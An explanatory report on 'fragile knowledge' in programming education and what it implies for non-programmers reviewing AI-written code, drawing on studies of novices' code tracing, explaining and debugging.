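# Fragile programming knowledge and non-experts' ability to find faults in AI-written code

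## What a reviewer of AI-written code has to do

People who have never learnt to program can now describe what they want in ordinary language and get working software from an AI assistant. Someone then has to decide whether the software is right, and often that is the person who asked for it. In research on programming courses, "fragile knowledge" means what a student has at least partly learnt but fails to use, or uses wrongly, when a task calls for it. The question is whether fragile knowledge also predicts how well non-programmers find faults in code that an AI wrote for them. Answering it first requires understanding what finding faults involves.

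Nobody has an exact count of these people, but there are many. On Lovable, a Swedish platform that builds websites and apps from written descriptions, 80% of builders describe their roles as non-technical, according to Lovable's *A first look at the build economy* (2026). Lovable's users start about a million new projects a week, according to company figures in The Next Web's *Lovable hit $500 million in revenue with 146 employees*. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports that in June "knowledge workers" made up about a fifth of the more than five million weekly users of Codex, its assistant for writing and running code, and that their number was growing more than three times as fast as that of developers. By August, Codex had more than 20 million weekly users, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI Codex活跃用户破2000万，Claude Code增速放缓* (2026), a column in the Chinese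 business press. Many of the knowledge workers use Codex for reports and spreadsheets, so their share of users overstates how many have code to review.

### Programs, specifications and faults

A program is a list of instructions that a computer carries out exactly as written. A specification states what the program is supposed to do, and can be anything from a hundred pages to one sentence typed to an AI assistant. A fault is a part of a program that makes it do something other than what its user wanted. Some faults stop the program with an error message, which shows that something is wrong. A silent fault produces no error message and leaves the output looking plausible.

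*I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (Zi, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with students who had just finished a first programming course. In one example, the specification asks for a function, a named piece of a program that takes an input and returns an output, to reverse the spelling of each word in a list and then sort the results alphabetically. An AI model wrote several versions, including a correct one that follows these steps in order and a faulty one that follows them and then reverses every word again.

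| Step | Input: cat, dog | Input: level, noon |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse each word | tac, god | level, noon |
| Sort the list | god, tac | level, noon |
| Reverse each word again (faulty version only) | dog, cat | level, noon |

For the input "cat, dog", the right output is "god, tac", but the faulty version returns "dog, cat" without an error message. The wrong output looks more plausible than the right one because it consists of ordinary English words, so someone who glanced at it without the specification in mind could easily prefer it.

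The third step is a fault only because it doesn't meet the specification. The faulty version sorts words by their endings and returns them in their normal spelling, which is how some rhyming dictionaries arrange their entries. Someone compiling such a dictionary would want the faulty version and have no use for the correct one. A reviewer who doesn't know what a program is for therefore can't tell whether it has a fault, however well they read code.

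A test consists of an input and the output the specification requires for it. The reviewer runs the program on the input and compares the result with the required output. The input "cat, dog" with the required output "god, tac" is a good test here because the faulty version fails it. The words "level" and "noon" are palindromes, so reversing them changes nothing and both versions return the same list. The choice of inputs matters far more than their number, since a hundred palindromes would miss the fault that the single word "cat" exposes.

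The alternative to running the program is tracing it, which means working through the code by hand, step by step, to find what it does with a given input. The table above is a trace. Producing one from the actual code takes some knowledge of Python, the programming language used in both versions. For example, the Python instruction to reverse a word is `[::-1]`, which a reader is unlikely to guess from knowing English. A reader who doesn't know Python might still find the fault in this case, because the faulty version has comments, which are notes for human readers that the computer ignores, and the one above the last step reads "reverse the words again". But plenty of code has no comments, and a comment doesn't have to match the code below it.

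### Who the reviewers are

Studies of AI-written code involve three groups of people, and it is easy to misapply a result about one group to another. Beginners are taking a first programming course or have just finished one. Non-programmers have no programming training, though they may have expertise in another field. Professional developers write and review code for a living. Here, a non-expert reviewer is a beginner or a non-programmer who must decide whether AI-written code is fit to use. The difference between these two groups matters when discussing fragile knowledge, because a beginner may have partly learnt what `[::-1]` means and fail to recall it, whereas a non-programmer has never learnt it.

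Most earlier research looked at professionals or computing students, as Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026) point out in *From Prompting to Verification*. They surveyed 162 people who make software by prompting an AI, split equally into professionals, novices and non-developers. Their non-developers correspond to non-programmers. Their novices are defined more loosely than the beginners above, since a few tutorials or a small personal project were enough to qualify. The groups reported different habits. About 45% of the professionals said they always check AI-written code before using it, and the only respondents who said they never check it were non-developers.

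All of this rests on how people describe themselves, and those descriptions can change. Fawzy and colleagues compared 96 participants' answers with the ones they had given about four weeks earlier, and 25 had moved to a different group. Only one had moved between non-developer and professional. Most of the changes were towards the novice label in the middle, so the boundaries of the "novice" group in this survey are uncertain. The labels may also partly reflect how much people code without AI. Once the analysis accounted for that, and for how long and how much people had used these tools, group membership no longer predicted how often they checked, but the amount of coding without AI did.

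Usage data from the companies define developers differently. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, sorted Codex users by the kind of request each had made most often in the previous month, and labelled those who mostly requested software work "Developer". A lawyer who mostly asks Codex to build small programs would count as a developer under that rule, even though the lawyer's ability to find faults in the code is in doubt. The fast growth they found among non-developers is therefore good evidence that Codex has spread beyond programmers, but weak evidence about how many non-programmers are reviewing code.

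### The steps of a review

A reviewer has to know what the program should do, find out what it does, notice any mismatch, locate the cause, judge whether it matters, and fix the program or ask for a fix. A person can be good at some of these tasks and unable to do others.

Knowing what the program should do takes knowledge of the task. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding assistant Claude Code, gives the example of an accountant who has never used Python. The accountant tells Claude exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce, and catches an unusual month-end case that the script gets wrong. Anthropic rates this accountant an expert at the task. In the typical session, the user made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only about 20% of those about how to do it, so most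 users have a fair idea of the specification but little idea of how the code meets it.

Even the specification is seldom complete. By default, Python sorts capital letters before lowercase ones, so the correct version of the word-reversing function returns `VT, tac` for the input `TV, cat`, whereas a dictionary would put `tac` first. The one-sentence specification leaves open which order is right, and the reviewer may not notice the ambiguity until an odd result turns up.

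A reviewer can find out what a program does by tracing the code, which takes knowledge of code, or by running it, which doesn't. The reviewer can also ask the AI to explain the code in plain words, but is then checking the explanation, which may not match the code. Someone without training can easily run the program on an input such as "cat, dog", but choosing an input that will expose a fault takes some idea of what could go wrong. A programmer who knows the usual ways code fails has an advantage there.

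To notice a mismatch, the reviewer has to work out separately what the program should return and what it does return. Zi and colleagues had their students do this for the same inputs, first from a description of the problem and then from the code. A reviewer who skips the first step has no expected output to compare with the actual output, "dog, cat". One who sees "reverse" and "sort" in the code, assumes it matches the specification, and skips the second step will report "god, tac", which the program never returns.

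Finding the cause of a fault is harder than noticing the fault. In the same experiment, 16 students thought that some piece of code was wrong but could not predict its output. Ten of them could say exactly where the code departed from the description. The other six could tell that there was a fault but could not connect it to what the program was meant to do. These are the students' own remarks, and the numbers are small, but they fit the example. From the output dog, cat alone, a sensible guess is that the program failed to reverse the words and sorted them in the wrong direction. The input bee, dog rules that out, because the faulty version returns it unchanged, and a backwards sort would have given dog, bee. A patient reviewer can make some progress by testing inputs like this, but a reviewer who can read the code can find the cause directly.

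Whether a fault matters depends on the task, although it may take a programmer to raise the question. The correct version of the function overwrites the list it was given, so the original words are lost. A test that checks only the output will not reveal this side effect. A reader who knows Python can see it in the code, but only somebody who knows how the rest of the program uses the list can say whether losing the original words does any harm.

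Repairing the program by hand takes knowledge of code, since the reviewer has to know to delete the last step. Asking the AI to repair it takes much less. A non-programmer who has noticed the mismatch can write "For cat, dog it should return god, tac, and it returns dog, cat", which is a complete and useful complaint. A vaguer complaint can make things worse. If the reviewer writes only that the words come out in the wrong order, the AI might reverse the direction of the sort. The program would then return cat, dog, which is still wrong, but the fault is harder to see because the words are in alphabetical order. The reviewer therefore has to check the new version after every repair.

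### Scoring a reviewer

Anthropic found that in sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached "verified success" 34% of the time and people in other occupations 29%. The gap is small, but it doesn't measure how well non-programmers review code. Verified success means that an AI model read the transcript, judged that the user had got what they set out to get, and found some hard sign of it, such as passing tests, saved changes or the user's own confirmation. A user who is deceived by a silent fault can still give that confirmation, so the figures show how often each group got programs they accepted, but not how many of those programs were faulty.

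To measure how well a reviewer finds faults, an experimenter needs programs whose faults are already known, and two rates. The hit rate is the share of faulty programs that the reviewer flags as faulty, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct programs flagged as faulty. A reviewer who flags 15 of 20 faulty programs and 5 of 20 correct ones has a hit rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 25%.

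Neither the hit rate nor the false-alarm rate means much alone. A reviewer can get a perfect hit rate by rejecting every program, or a perfect false-alarm rate of zero by accepting every program. Flipping a coin gives about 50% on both. The two rates are equal in each case because the reviewer's verdict doesn't depend on the program. A hit rate higher than the false-alarm rate shows some ability to tell good code from bad. Two reviewers can have the same gap between the rates but differ in caution. For example, one might have a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 50%, and the other 50% and 10%. Which reviewer is preferable depends on how much harm missed faults and needless rejections do, and on how common faults are.

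A reviewer can also score a hit by accident. A non-programmer might flag the faulty word-reversing function only because `[::-1]` looks like a typing error, without understanding the code. The correct version also contains `[::-1]`, so the same reviewer would flag it too, but only an experiment that includes correct programs would reveal this mistake.

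## What fragile knowledge means

In *Fragile knowledge and neglected strategies in novice programmers* (1986), the education researchers David Perkins and Fay Martin pointed out that students who seem to lack some piece of programming knowledge may have learnt it, since a hint can sometimes draw it out. They named such knowledge "fragile". Robins, Rountree and Rountree's review of research on how people learn to program, *Learning and Teaching Programming* (2003), lists three forms of it: missing, inert and misplaced.

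### The forms of fragile knowledge

Inert knowledge is knowledge that a student has learnt but doesn't use. For example, a student who learnt last month that `[::-1]` reverses a word in Python might get stuck this month on a program that detects palindromes, because they don't see that the exercise calls for it. When the teacher asks what makes "level" a palindrome, the student may answer that it reads the same backwards, and then write `[::-1]` without further help.

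Misplaced knowledge is knowledge that a student applies where it doesn't fit. Suppose the same student once had a list of exam scores in rising order, 3, 5, 9, and used `[::-1]` to put the highest first. When the next list is 5, 9, 3, the student uses `[::-1]` again. This creates a silent fault, because `[::-1]` only reverses the list and doesn't compare the scores, so the result is 3, 9, 5.

Missing knowledge, which Robins and colleagues describe as "forgotten", fits the definition less well. It is odd to say that a student still has the knowledge after forgetting `[::-1]` so thoroughly that no reminder helps. The category makes more sense when the student remembers something. For example, a student might remember that some punctuation in square brackets goes after the word, fail to reproduce it, and still pick out the right version when the teacher writes down three. This partly forgotten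 knowledge counts as fragile, unlike what a person never learnt, which is absent knowledge.

Students can also know every part of a program but put the parts together wrongly. One study in the review, by Spohrer, Soloway and Pope (1989), found that a common source of error was "merged plans", in which the student uses one piece of code for two jobs that need separate pieces. For example, a program might have to report how many numbers the user typed and their sum. A student who knows how to do both might use a single variable, which is a named place to store a value, for the count and the sum. The program then adds each new number, plus one, to that variable. After 5 and 7 the variable holds 14, when the sum is 12 and the count is 2. A student who splits the variable in two as soon as someone asks what it is supposed to hold already had the necessary knowledge, while one who can't see why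 a single variable won't work lacks something more basic.

### What a hint can show

The test for fragile knowledge is whether a hint brings it back. This is hard to apply because too strong a hint teaches the student the answer. A teacher who says "put two colons and a minus one in square brackets after the word" can get the right code even from a student who never knew it. Asking what makes a word a palindrome reveals nothing about Python, so a student who then writes `[::-1]` must have known it already. A teacher can give hints of increasing strength, and the weaker the hint that works, the more the student probably knew. A successful hint shows only that this student's knowledge was fragile on this task, not how many other students fail for the same reason.

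Fragile knowledge can fail in familiar settings as well as new ones, so the common summary that it works in familiar settings and fails in new ones is only partly right. Robins and colleagues do report that what novices know tends to be tied to a particular context. But a student can also fail to use an instruction in an exercise almost identical to last month's, then remember it after a hint. Misplaced knowledge often causes mistakes because a task looks familiar when it isn't, as the second list of scores did. Many failures in new settings also have nothing to do with fragile knowledge. A student who has only worked with lists may not understand code that queries a database because nobody has taught the student about databases.

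Some later research uses the term loosely. De Raadt, Toleman and Watson, for example, support the claim that novices' knowledge can be fragile by citing studies of students' test results. A student with fragile knowledge may score poorly, but so may one who never learnt the material, and researchers can't tell which is the case unless they follow up the wrong answers.

### Telling fragile knowledge from other failures

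Absent knowledge is the most important thing to rule out, and a bright student can make that difficult. Suppose a student knows that `[::2]` picks out every second letter of a word but has never met a negative number in that position. The teacher asks what a step of minus one might do, and the student works out that it would go through the word backwards. The student has just learnt something new, but it looks as if the hint revived inert knowledge. One check is to give the same hint to people who have had the same lessons except the one on negative steps. If they do equally well, the hint is supplying the knowledge.

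A misconception is a wrong belief that the student holds with some stability, so a hint has nothing correct to bring back. Gale and Sentance, in research on the teaching of debugging, treat fragile knowledge and misconceptions as separate sources of students' errors. One misconception in Robins and colleagues' review concerns the "while" loop, which repeats some instructions for as long as a condition holds. The computer tests the condition once per round, but some novices, going by the English word, expect it to watch the condition continuously. The difference matters in a program like this one:

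```
count = 0
while count < 3:
    count = count + 1
    print(count)
```

The program prints 1, 2 and 3. A student who thinks the computer watches the condition all the time will predict only 1 and 2, because `count` reaches 3 just before the last printing. A student who knows the rule might also predict 1 and 2 after seeing "less than 3" and not thinking further. The teacher can tell the two apart by asking when the computer tests the condition. If the student says "at the start of each round" and then corrects the prediction, the knowledge was inert, but a student who says "all the time" and stands by the prediction has a misconception.

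A single question may not show what a student knows, though. *Mired in the Web* (2015) describes learning to program in stages adapted from Jean Piaget's theory of child development. It portrays students at the earliest stage as applying both correct and mistaken ideas inconsistently, and calls their knowledge fragile. Such a student could explain the loop correctly one day and incorrectly the next.

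Researchers have also disagreed about how much trouble misconceptions cause. Robins and colleagues describe a study by Spohrer and Soloway of a semester-long course at Yale in Pascal, a language then common in teaching. It found that misunderstandings of individual instructions were less widespread than people generally believed, and that many faults came from difficulty fitting the pieces of a program together. In *A diagnosis of beginning programmers' misconceptions of BASIC programming statements*, Bayman and Mayer (1983) taught 30 undergraduates BASIC, another beginners' language, using a self-paced manual. They then tested what the students thought happened inside the computer when it carried out each of nine kinds of statement. Students who did adequately when asked to write programs still had misconceptions about the statements in them. The two findings can both be right, because Spohrer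 and Soloway studied the faults in students' programs, and a student can write a working loop by following a familiar pattern while holding a false belief about how it works.

Careless slips are easy to confuse with fragile knowledge. A student who means to reverse a word with `[::-1]` but types `[::1]` gets the word back unchanged and no error message. Asking the student to look at the line again will probably fix a slip, but it might also remind a student who had half forgotten the minus sign. Later exercises are more informative, because a student who merely slipped will get most such lines right, while one with fragile knowledge is likely to need prompting again.

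Overconfidence is a mistaken judgement about one's own knowledge or work, and it can accompany fragile knowledge. Suppose a student declares a program correct without tracing it, then traces it on request and finds a fault. The student knew how to trace but didn't, and was also too sure of the program, which may well explain the failure to trace. Fragile knowledge can also occur without overconfidence, since a student who doubts everything may leave useful knowledge unused. Robins and colleagues cite their own earlier survey of students in an introductory course, in which the grade that students expected was the most reliable predictor of how well they did. Within two weeks of starting, students had a reasonably accurate idea of their prospects. So it would be wrong to assume that beginners generally misjudge their ability, although predicting a grade is very different from judging whether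 a particular program works.

### Neglected strategies

The "neglected strategies" in Perkins and Martin's title are things that students know how to do but don't do. Robins and colleagues distinguish programming knowledge, such as being able to state how a loop works, from strategies, which are ways of using that knowledge. Strategies can be fragile too. The clearest example is tracing, which some students know how to do but don't do when their program goes wrong.

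Robins and colleagues distinguish the program its writer intended from the program as it actually is. A student who rereads the code without tracing it may see only the intended program, and so miss faults. Suppose the writer of the loop above wanted it to print 0, 1 and 2. On rereading, the writer sees a starting value of zero, a limit of three and an instruction to print, and everything seems to be in place. Tracing the first round is enough to expose the fault, because `count` starts at 0 and the next instruction makes it 1 before the program prints it. Each instruction works on whatever the earlier ones have left behind, which beginners sometimes forget, according to the education researcher Benedict du Boulay.

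Novices who can trace code may not do so partly because they know what they meant by it and tend to assume that the computer will interpret it the same way. Spohrer and Soloway noted this assumption when writing about students' own programs. It leaves little reason to trace, since the result seems known in advance. In a later study, Perkins and several colleagues described tracing as "taking the computer's point of view", which the assumption prevents.

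The same later study found that novices are often poor at tracing, so a student who fails to trace may lack the skill rather than neglect to use it. Here too, the teacher can find out by asking. If the student promptly produces a correct trace, they had the skill but weren't using it. If the trace is wrong, the student needs to learn to trace, and advice to "check your work" won't help much. Neglect or lack of skill could also explain why novices spend little time planning or testing their programs, and why they tend to make small local repairs when the whole approach needs changing.

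How students respond when they get stuck also affects how much of their knowledge they show. Perkins and his colleagues described some students as "stoppers", who give up when they hit a problem or can't see how to go on, and seem to lose all hope of solving it by themselves. Others are "movers", who keep trying things and changing their code. Students who get frustrated or upset by mistakes seem more likely to become stoppers.

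A stopper may hand in a blank page while knowing most of what the exercise required, so a teacher who sees only the written work can mistake fragile knowledge for absent knowledge. Movers give a teacher more evidence of what they know, but they can keep changing the code without understanding it. A mover who wants the loop to print 0, 1 and 2 might change the 3 to a 2, see 1 and 2, change the starting value to minus one, and then see 0, 1 and 2. The program now works, but the mover may not know why and may be no better prepared for the next loop. Persistence helps most when the student also traces the code, since a trace shows which change is worth trying.

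### Is fragility in the student or in the situation?

*Expanding Models of Cognition within Computing Education Research* (2016), a paper drafted for a research conference, challenges the view of knowledge used so far in this report, in which knowledge is stored in a student's memory and the student either retrieves it or doesn't. The paper criticizes research on misconceptions, but its argument also applies to fragile knowledge. It draws on work in science education, where researchers have argued since the 1990s that what a student says need not reflect a stored belief. The student may assemble an idea on the spot from smaller pieces that the situation brings to mind. For example, people think of a rubber band around a newspaper as something that binds, and of a rubber band with a weight bobbing on it as something springy, so it makes little sense to ask which is their real concept of a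 rubber band.

The paper applies this to an interview that Bonar and Soloway published in 1983. A student had sketched a Pascal program to average ten numbers, with one line that added 1 to a count and another that added the latest number to a sum. The interviewer asked whether these were the same kind of statement. The student said they weren't, because the first kept the loop under control, while the second stored information to take out of the loop afterwards. Pea and Kurland took this as a sign that the student expected Pascal to know what the programmer intended. The paper argues that the question was vague. The two lines have the same form, and Pascal treats them alike, but they serve different purposes, and a person reading the program has good reason to tell them apart. On this reading, the student gave a sensible answer about purpose rather than form.

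The alternative reading is plausible, but the interview can't establish it. The paper accepts that students need to see what the two lines have in common, and that a programmer who expects Pascal to guess intentions will run into trouble. In another of its examples, a student looked at some Java code and said that turkey, ham and roast beef would go into a list called "meats", though no line of the code put them there. The original researchers called this a misconception. The paper treats it as the beginning of a good design, since a programmer could sensibly arrange for kinds of meat to go into such a list, but admits that this is conjecture because nobody explored the idea with the student.

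It would have helped to give the student a hint by asking which line put the turkey in the list. If the student had searched, found no such line and withdrawn the claim, that would have shown that they had the relevant knowledge but hadn't used it. Pointing to the line that only creates the list would have shown that they were wrong about Java. The hint test would therefore have supplied the evidence that both sides lacked, and the situational view gives no reason to abandon it.

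The objection is more serious when people interpret a hint that fails. The paper retells a classroom episode in which a pupil, Erin, explained very well that an empty juice box collapses when someone sucks on the straw because the air that had been pushing the sides out is gone. The teacher then steered the class towards the word "pressure". Erin became hesitant and said that pressure was hard to explain, although she had just explained it. The teacher's help had made her knowledge disappear, and a hint full of technical terms might do the same to a programming student. A successful hint is therefore good evidence that the student had the knowledge, provided that the hint didn't teach it, but an unsuccessful hint is much weaker evidence that the student lacked it.

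"Fragile" describes how a person did on a particular task with a particular amount of help. The same person may do better or worse when either changes, so the word is a poor label for a student, or even for a student's knowledge of a topic. The same caution applies to "stopper" and "mover", because a student who gives up on one problem may persist with another.

Fragile knowledge is still different from absent knowledge. People who never learnt what `[::-1]` means won't recall it in any situation, but a change of situation can alter what a task requires them to know. The paper describes how a programmer might debug an animation in which an object is supposed to speed up. The programmer adds code that leaves a dot on the screen at each position the object passes through. If the dots are evenly spaced, the object isn't accelerating, and the calculation behind its movement is probably at fault.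 Adding the dots requires programming, but noticing that they are evenly spaced and knowing what that means require only a little physics.

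## Writing, reading and debugging code in programming courses

People who review AI-written code have to understand programs they did not write, but programming courses mostly teach students to write their own. Studies of students suggest that writing code, reading it and finding its faults are related abilities, but that a student can have one without the others.

### What students can write after a first course

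In *A multi-national, multi-institutional study of assessment of programming skills* (McCracken, Almstrum and colleagues, 2001), a group of computing teachers led by Michael McCracken tested whether students could program after their first one or two courses. They gave 216 students at four universities an hour or an hour and a half to write a simple calculator. Depending on the version, it had to work out sums written the usual way, such as 3 + 4, or with the operation last, as in 3 4 +. The teachers thought a student at the end of the first year should finish even the hardest version in about an hour and a half, but the average score was 22.9 out of 110.

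Many of the programs looked better than they worked. Students earned 46% of the points for style, which included comments and layout, but only 24% of those for running without errors and 3% of those for handling input correctly.

Average scores also differed widely between universities, with 43 points at one and between 9 and 14 at the other three. At the highest-scoring university, the exercise was a compulsory exam, and the instructor had given students a complete solution to a similar problem beforehand. Instructors also marked their own students' work, so some of the gap may come from the marking. McCracken and colleagues admitted that they had misjudged how hard the exercises were, since the version they thought easiest was hard for students who had never studied stacks, a way of storing values that suits the 3 4 + notation. The low scores are good evidence that many students couldn't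 write this program in the time allowed, but they aren't enough to establish the reason.

The group described programming as solving a problem in five steps: work out what the problem requires, split it into smaller problems, solve those, combine the solutions and check the result. Many students seemed stuck at the first step. Raymond Lister, who taught programming in Sydney, suspected a simpler cause. In *On the Cognitive Development of the Novice Programmer*, Lister (2020) recalls setting a multiple-choice exam in 1999 because the school couldn't afford to mark written code. Lister worried that the exam would be too easy because nobody had to write a program, but the students did poorly.

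### Predicting what code does

Some of the questions from that kind of exam became an international test. Lister, Adams and colleagues (2004), in *A Multi-National Study of Reading and Tracing Skills in Novice Programmers*, collected answers from 941 students in seven countries, most of them at or near the end of their first semester of programming. Of these, 556 attempted all twelve questions. For some questions, students had to predict what a piece of code would produce. For others, they were told the purpose of some incomplete code and had to choose which of several lines would complete it.

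One question of medium difficulty used the following code, translated here from Java into Python. Positions in a Python list start at 0, so `a[3]` is the last number in a list of four.

```
a = [1, 2, 4, 7]
b = [1, 2, 5, 7]
i = 3
j = 3
count = 0
while i > 0 and j > 0:
    if a[i] == b[j]:
        count = count + 1
        i = i - 1
        j = j - 1
    elif a[i] < b[j]:
        j = j - 1
    else:
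        i = i - 1
```

The program starts at the end of both lists and works backwards, counting the numbers that appear in both.

| i and j | Numbers compared | Count afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 7 and 7 | 1 |
| 2 and 2 | 4 and 5 | 1 |
| 2 and 1 | 4 and 2 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 and 2 | 2 |
| 0 and 0 | none, because the loop stops | 2 |

The lists have three numbers in common, but the answer is 2 because the loop stops before it compares the first number in each list. About 65% of students got this right. Among those who scored between 5 and 7 on the whole test, about 30% chose 3.

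One student who chose 3 while thinking aloud said that the code "pretty much counts similar digits in the arrays". Lister and colleagues wanted to encourage this style of reading, which looks past the individual lines to their purpose. But it would have misled a reviewer, because the student gave the answer for the program that somebody presumably meant to write. All eight interviewees from the top-scoring group with usable recordings traced the code meticulously and got 2, and none of them mentioned its purpose while working out the answer.

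The 556 students who attempted every question on the test got an average of 60% right. About 23% of them answered four or fewer questions correctly, when guessing alone would give two or three right answers. More than half of the 556 came from a single institution, and excluding it raises the share of low scorers to 29%.

Lister and colleagues used these results to question whether weak problem solving explained the calculator scores. Weak problem solving is a likely explanation when a student can reliably read code but can't write something similar. But many students in their study couldn't reliably read a dozen lines, so they lacked something needed before problem solving can begin. The two studies tested different students, so they can't show how many of the calculator programs failed because of weak reading.

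Lister and colleagues called these students' grasp of the basics, including skills such as tracing, "fragile". A wrong multiple-choice answer doesn't show whether knowledge is fragile or absent, but some of their other evidence does. One interviewee kept confusing a position in a list with the number stored there and got the first four questions wrong. The student then noticed the mistake without being taught anything new and answered five of the remaining eight correctly. This is what one would expect if the student had already learnt the distinction but wasn't using it.

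Another possible case is a question that 51% of students answered correctly. The most popular wrong answer made a loop stop one place short of the end of a list. Students who chose it knew that the last position in a list of six is 5, but overlooked that "less than 5" excludes it. On the next question, which also required a stopping condition for a loop, 73% were right. Lister and colleagues suggest that a similar condition elsewhere in the harder question distracted students, and one interviewee said they had chosen their answer because it matched that condition. If so, this was misplaced knowledge, although the second question may have been easier.

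Students also tended to do better when they wrote things down while reading code. The researchers examined the scratch work of 56 students, who got 77% of answers right when they kept a table of changing values and 50% when they wrote nothing. Careful students may be more likely both to make tables and to get answers right, so this doesn't prove that the tables helped. Still, 55% of the students wrote nothing on the question about the stopping condition, where a short trace would have exposed the error.

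### From tracing code to explaining it

The stages of learning in *Mired in the Web* come from *Concrete and Other Neo-Piagetian Forms of Reasoning in the Novice Programmer* (Lister, 2011). At the first stage, beginners can't trace code reliably, and they may switch between correct and mistaken ideas even within a single trace, according to Teague and Lister (2014). At the second stage, they trace accurately but can work out what code is for only by comparing its inputs with its outputs. At the third stage, they can reason about the code's purpose by reading it, without choosing particular values.

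A test described in *Mired in the Web* illustrates the difference between the last two stages. In the second week of a course, 254 students answered eight short questions, one of which used this code:

```
x = 7
y = 5
z = 0
z = x
x = y
y = z
```

The program swaps the values of `x` and `y`, using `z` to hold the old value of `x`. Students had to say what they observed about the final values. Of the 144 students who had answered both of the test's main tracing questions correctly, 55 failed to give the right answer. When a similar question left out the starting values, 79 of the 144 failed to explain the code. Charlotte, a student who worked through the problem aloud, correctly found that `x` ended as 5 and `y` as 7, then said, "I don't know what I observe".

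*A Qualitative Think Aloud Study of the Early Neo-Piagetian Stages of Reasoning* (Teague, Corney and colleagues, 2013) also found students reasoning at the first two stages, although most teaching implicitly assumes the third. The order of the stages is plausible, but the evidence for distinct stages is weaker than the evidence that a student's ability to trace code can differ from their ability to explain it. The second-week test covered only very simple instructions, and the published interviews are a small selection. The account also allows a student to show signs of several stages at once, which makes it hard to find a result that would count against it.

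The second stage may sometimes be enough for finding faults. Suppose a program tries to swap the values without `z`, using only `x = y` and then `y = x`. Both variables end up as 5. A student who can trace the code and knows that the values should change places will notice this, even if they couldn't have explained the correct version. But they also need to trace it with two different values, since the fault doesn't show if both start as 5. A student at the third stage can see from the code that the first instruction overwrites the old value of `x`, whatever the values are.

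Tracing every possibility soon becomes impractical in longer programs. In a talk based on the same research, Lister (2020) compared students who have mastered only tracing to people whose only tool is a hammer, because these students use tracing for everything, including finding bugs (faults in programs).

### Students who can write code but not explain it

The swap test also asked students to write a swap. About 45% of the 144 students who could trace code wrote the swap correctly, but roughly a quarter of those who did couldn't explain the similar code they were shown. A student can write a familiar pattern from memory without being able to recognise it when the variables have different names.

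The 30 undergraduates in Bayman and Mayer's *A diagnosis of beginning programmers’ misconceptions of BASIC programming statements* showed a similar gap between writing BASIC and understanding its statements. They had misconceptions even though they had been able to practise on a computer while learning. Lister and colleagues, by contrast, found only one common misconception in the answers to their twelve questions. Many students didn't realise that Java's `return` instruction ends a loop immediately. But the studies tested different things, and a student can predict the output of many programs correctly with a vague or mistaken idea of what happens inside the computer.

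Lister describes exam data from BRACElet, a project in which computing teachers compared students' tracing, explaining and writing of code. Neither tracing marks nor explaining marks alone were closely related to writing marks, but the two combined were. A student who writes programs well is therefore more likely to read them well than one who writes them poorly, although the writing mark is an unreliable guide for any individual. An earlier review, from 1996 by Leon Winslow, found "very little correspondence" between the two abilities, as quoted by Robins and colleagues, but that now looks too strong.

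Debugging may be further removed from writing. Allen and Bidjerano (2016), in *Work In Progress Report*, gave 145 students at a small American college a short test that included two debugging questions. Only 38% answered the first correctly and 37% the second. The researchers sorted the students into two groups, and even in the stronger one only about 55% and 53% answered correctly. Debugging success was only weakly related to the other skills, with correlations of about 0.3 for one of the writing questions, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Allen and Bidjerano took this as a sign that debugging is a fairly distinct ability. But a single right-or-wrong question is a crude measure of any ability, which can by itself make correlations look weak.

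### How professionals understand a program

Professionals differ from beginners most clearly in how well they understand how a program's parts work together. *Mental Representations of Programs by Novices and Experts* (Fix, Wiedenbeck and Scholtz, 1993) compared 20 students who had recently finished a first course in Pascal with 20 professionals who had a median of seven years' experience. Everyone spent 15 minutes studying a 135-line program that handled student data, then answered questions about it from memory. The program used only operations that the students' courses had covered. It had a main program and nine procedures, which are named pieces of code that other parts of the program can run.

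| What the question asked for | Students' average | Professionals' average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program's main goals | 5.50 | 6.15 | 7 |
| What very simple pieces of code do | 3.7 | 4.0 | 4 |
| What more complex pieces of code do | 1.7 | 3.7 | 4 |
| What two of the procedures contribute | 2.8 | 5.2 | 7 |
| How those procedures do it | 0.85 | 2.90 | 4 |
| Which procedures call which | 3.40 | 6.03 | 7 |
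| Which names refer to the same data | 1.43 | 3.55 | 7 |

The differences in the first two rows were not statistically significant. Students could say what the program was for and explain a line that added one to a counter. They had much more trouble with mid-sized pieces of code, such as a procedure that sorts or searches a list, and with how data passed from one procedure to another under different names.

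Memory explains some of this, because participants no longer had the program in front of them. It can't easily explain the difference on the more complex pieces of code, which were reprinted with the questions. Descriptive names probably helped students identify the program's goals, and a reader can learn what a procedure is meant to do from its name without checking that it does it. Fix and colleagues suggest that students also read programs in a less useful order and may lack skill at tracing. Some professionals found the task odd because they normally read a program for a reason, such as finding a bug, so the results show what they can understand rather than what they always try to understand.

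### Finding and repairing faults

In *Representing and Teaching Knowledge for Troubleshooting/Debugging*, Wescourt and Hemphill (1978) studied a large amount of data from students learning to program, and a smaller amount from experienced and inexperienced programmers debugging. They concluded that some inexperienced programmers test too little to discover that their programs have faults. When these programmers do find a fault, they make poor use of the evidence about its effects, rush into small and sometimes irrational repairs, and fail to retrace their steps when a repair doesn't work. Wescourt and Hemphill called these conclusions informal because their attempt to analyse the strategies more rigorously had failed.

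The program that counts matching numbers shows how these habits can combine. A student who expects 3 and sees 2 might start `count` at 1 instead of 0, which gives 3. Testing the new version on the lists `[3, 7]` and `[4, 7]` would reveal the mistake, because it returns 2 where the original correctly returns 1. If the student later finds the real cause and changes both conditions from `> 0` to `>= 0`, but forgets to set `count` back to 0, the program returns 4 for the original lists and the correct repair appears to have failed.

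If students merely neglect good strategies, reminding them should help. Wescourt and Hemphill tested this by giving some beginners a text that explained a few general debugging strategies. These students seemed to use some of the strategies slightly more than a comparison group, but they were no more successful at solving the test problems. The study was small and had several methodological flaws, so it can't rule out a benefit. Its result fits the researchers' view that experts succeed mainly because of specific knowledge from experience, and don't necessarily have better general strategies.

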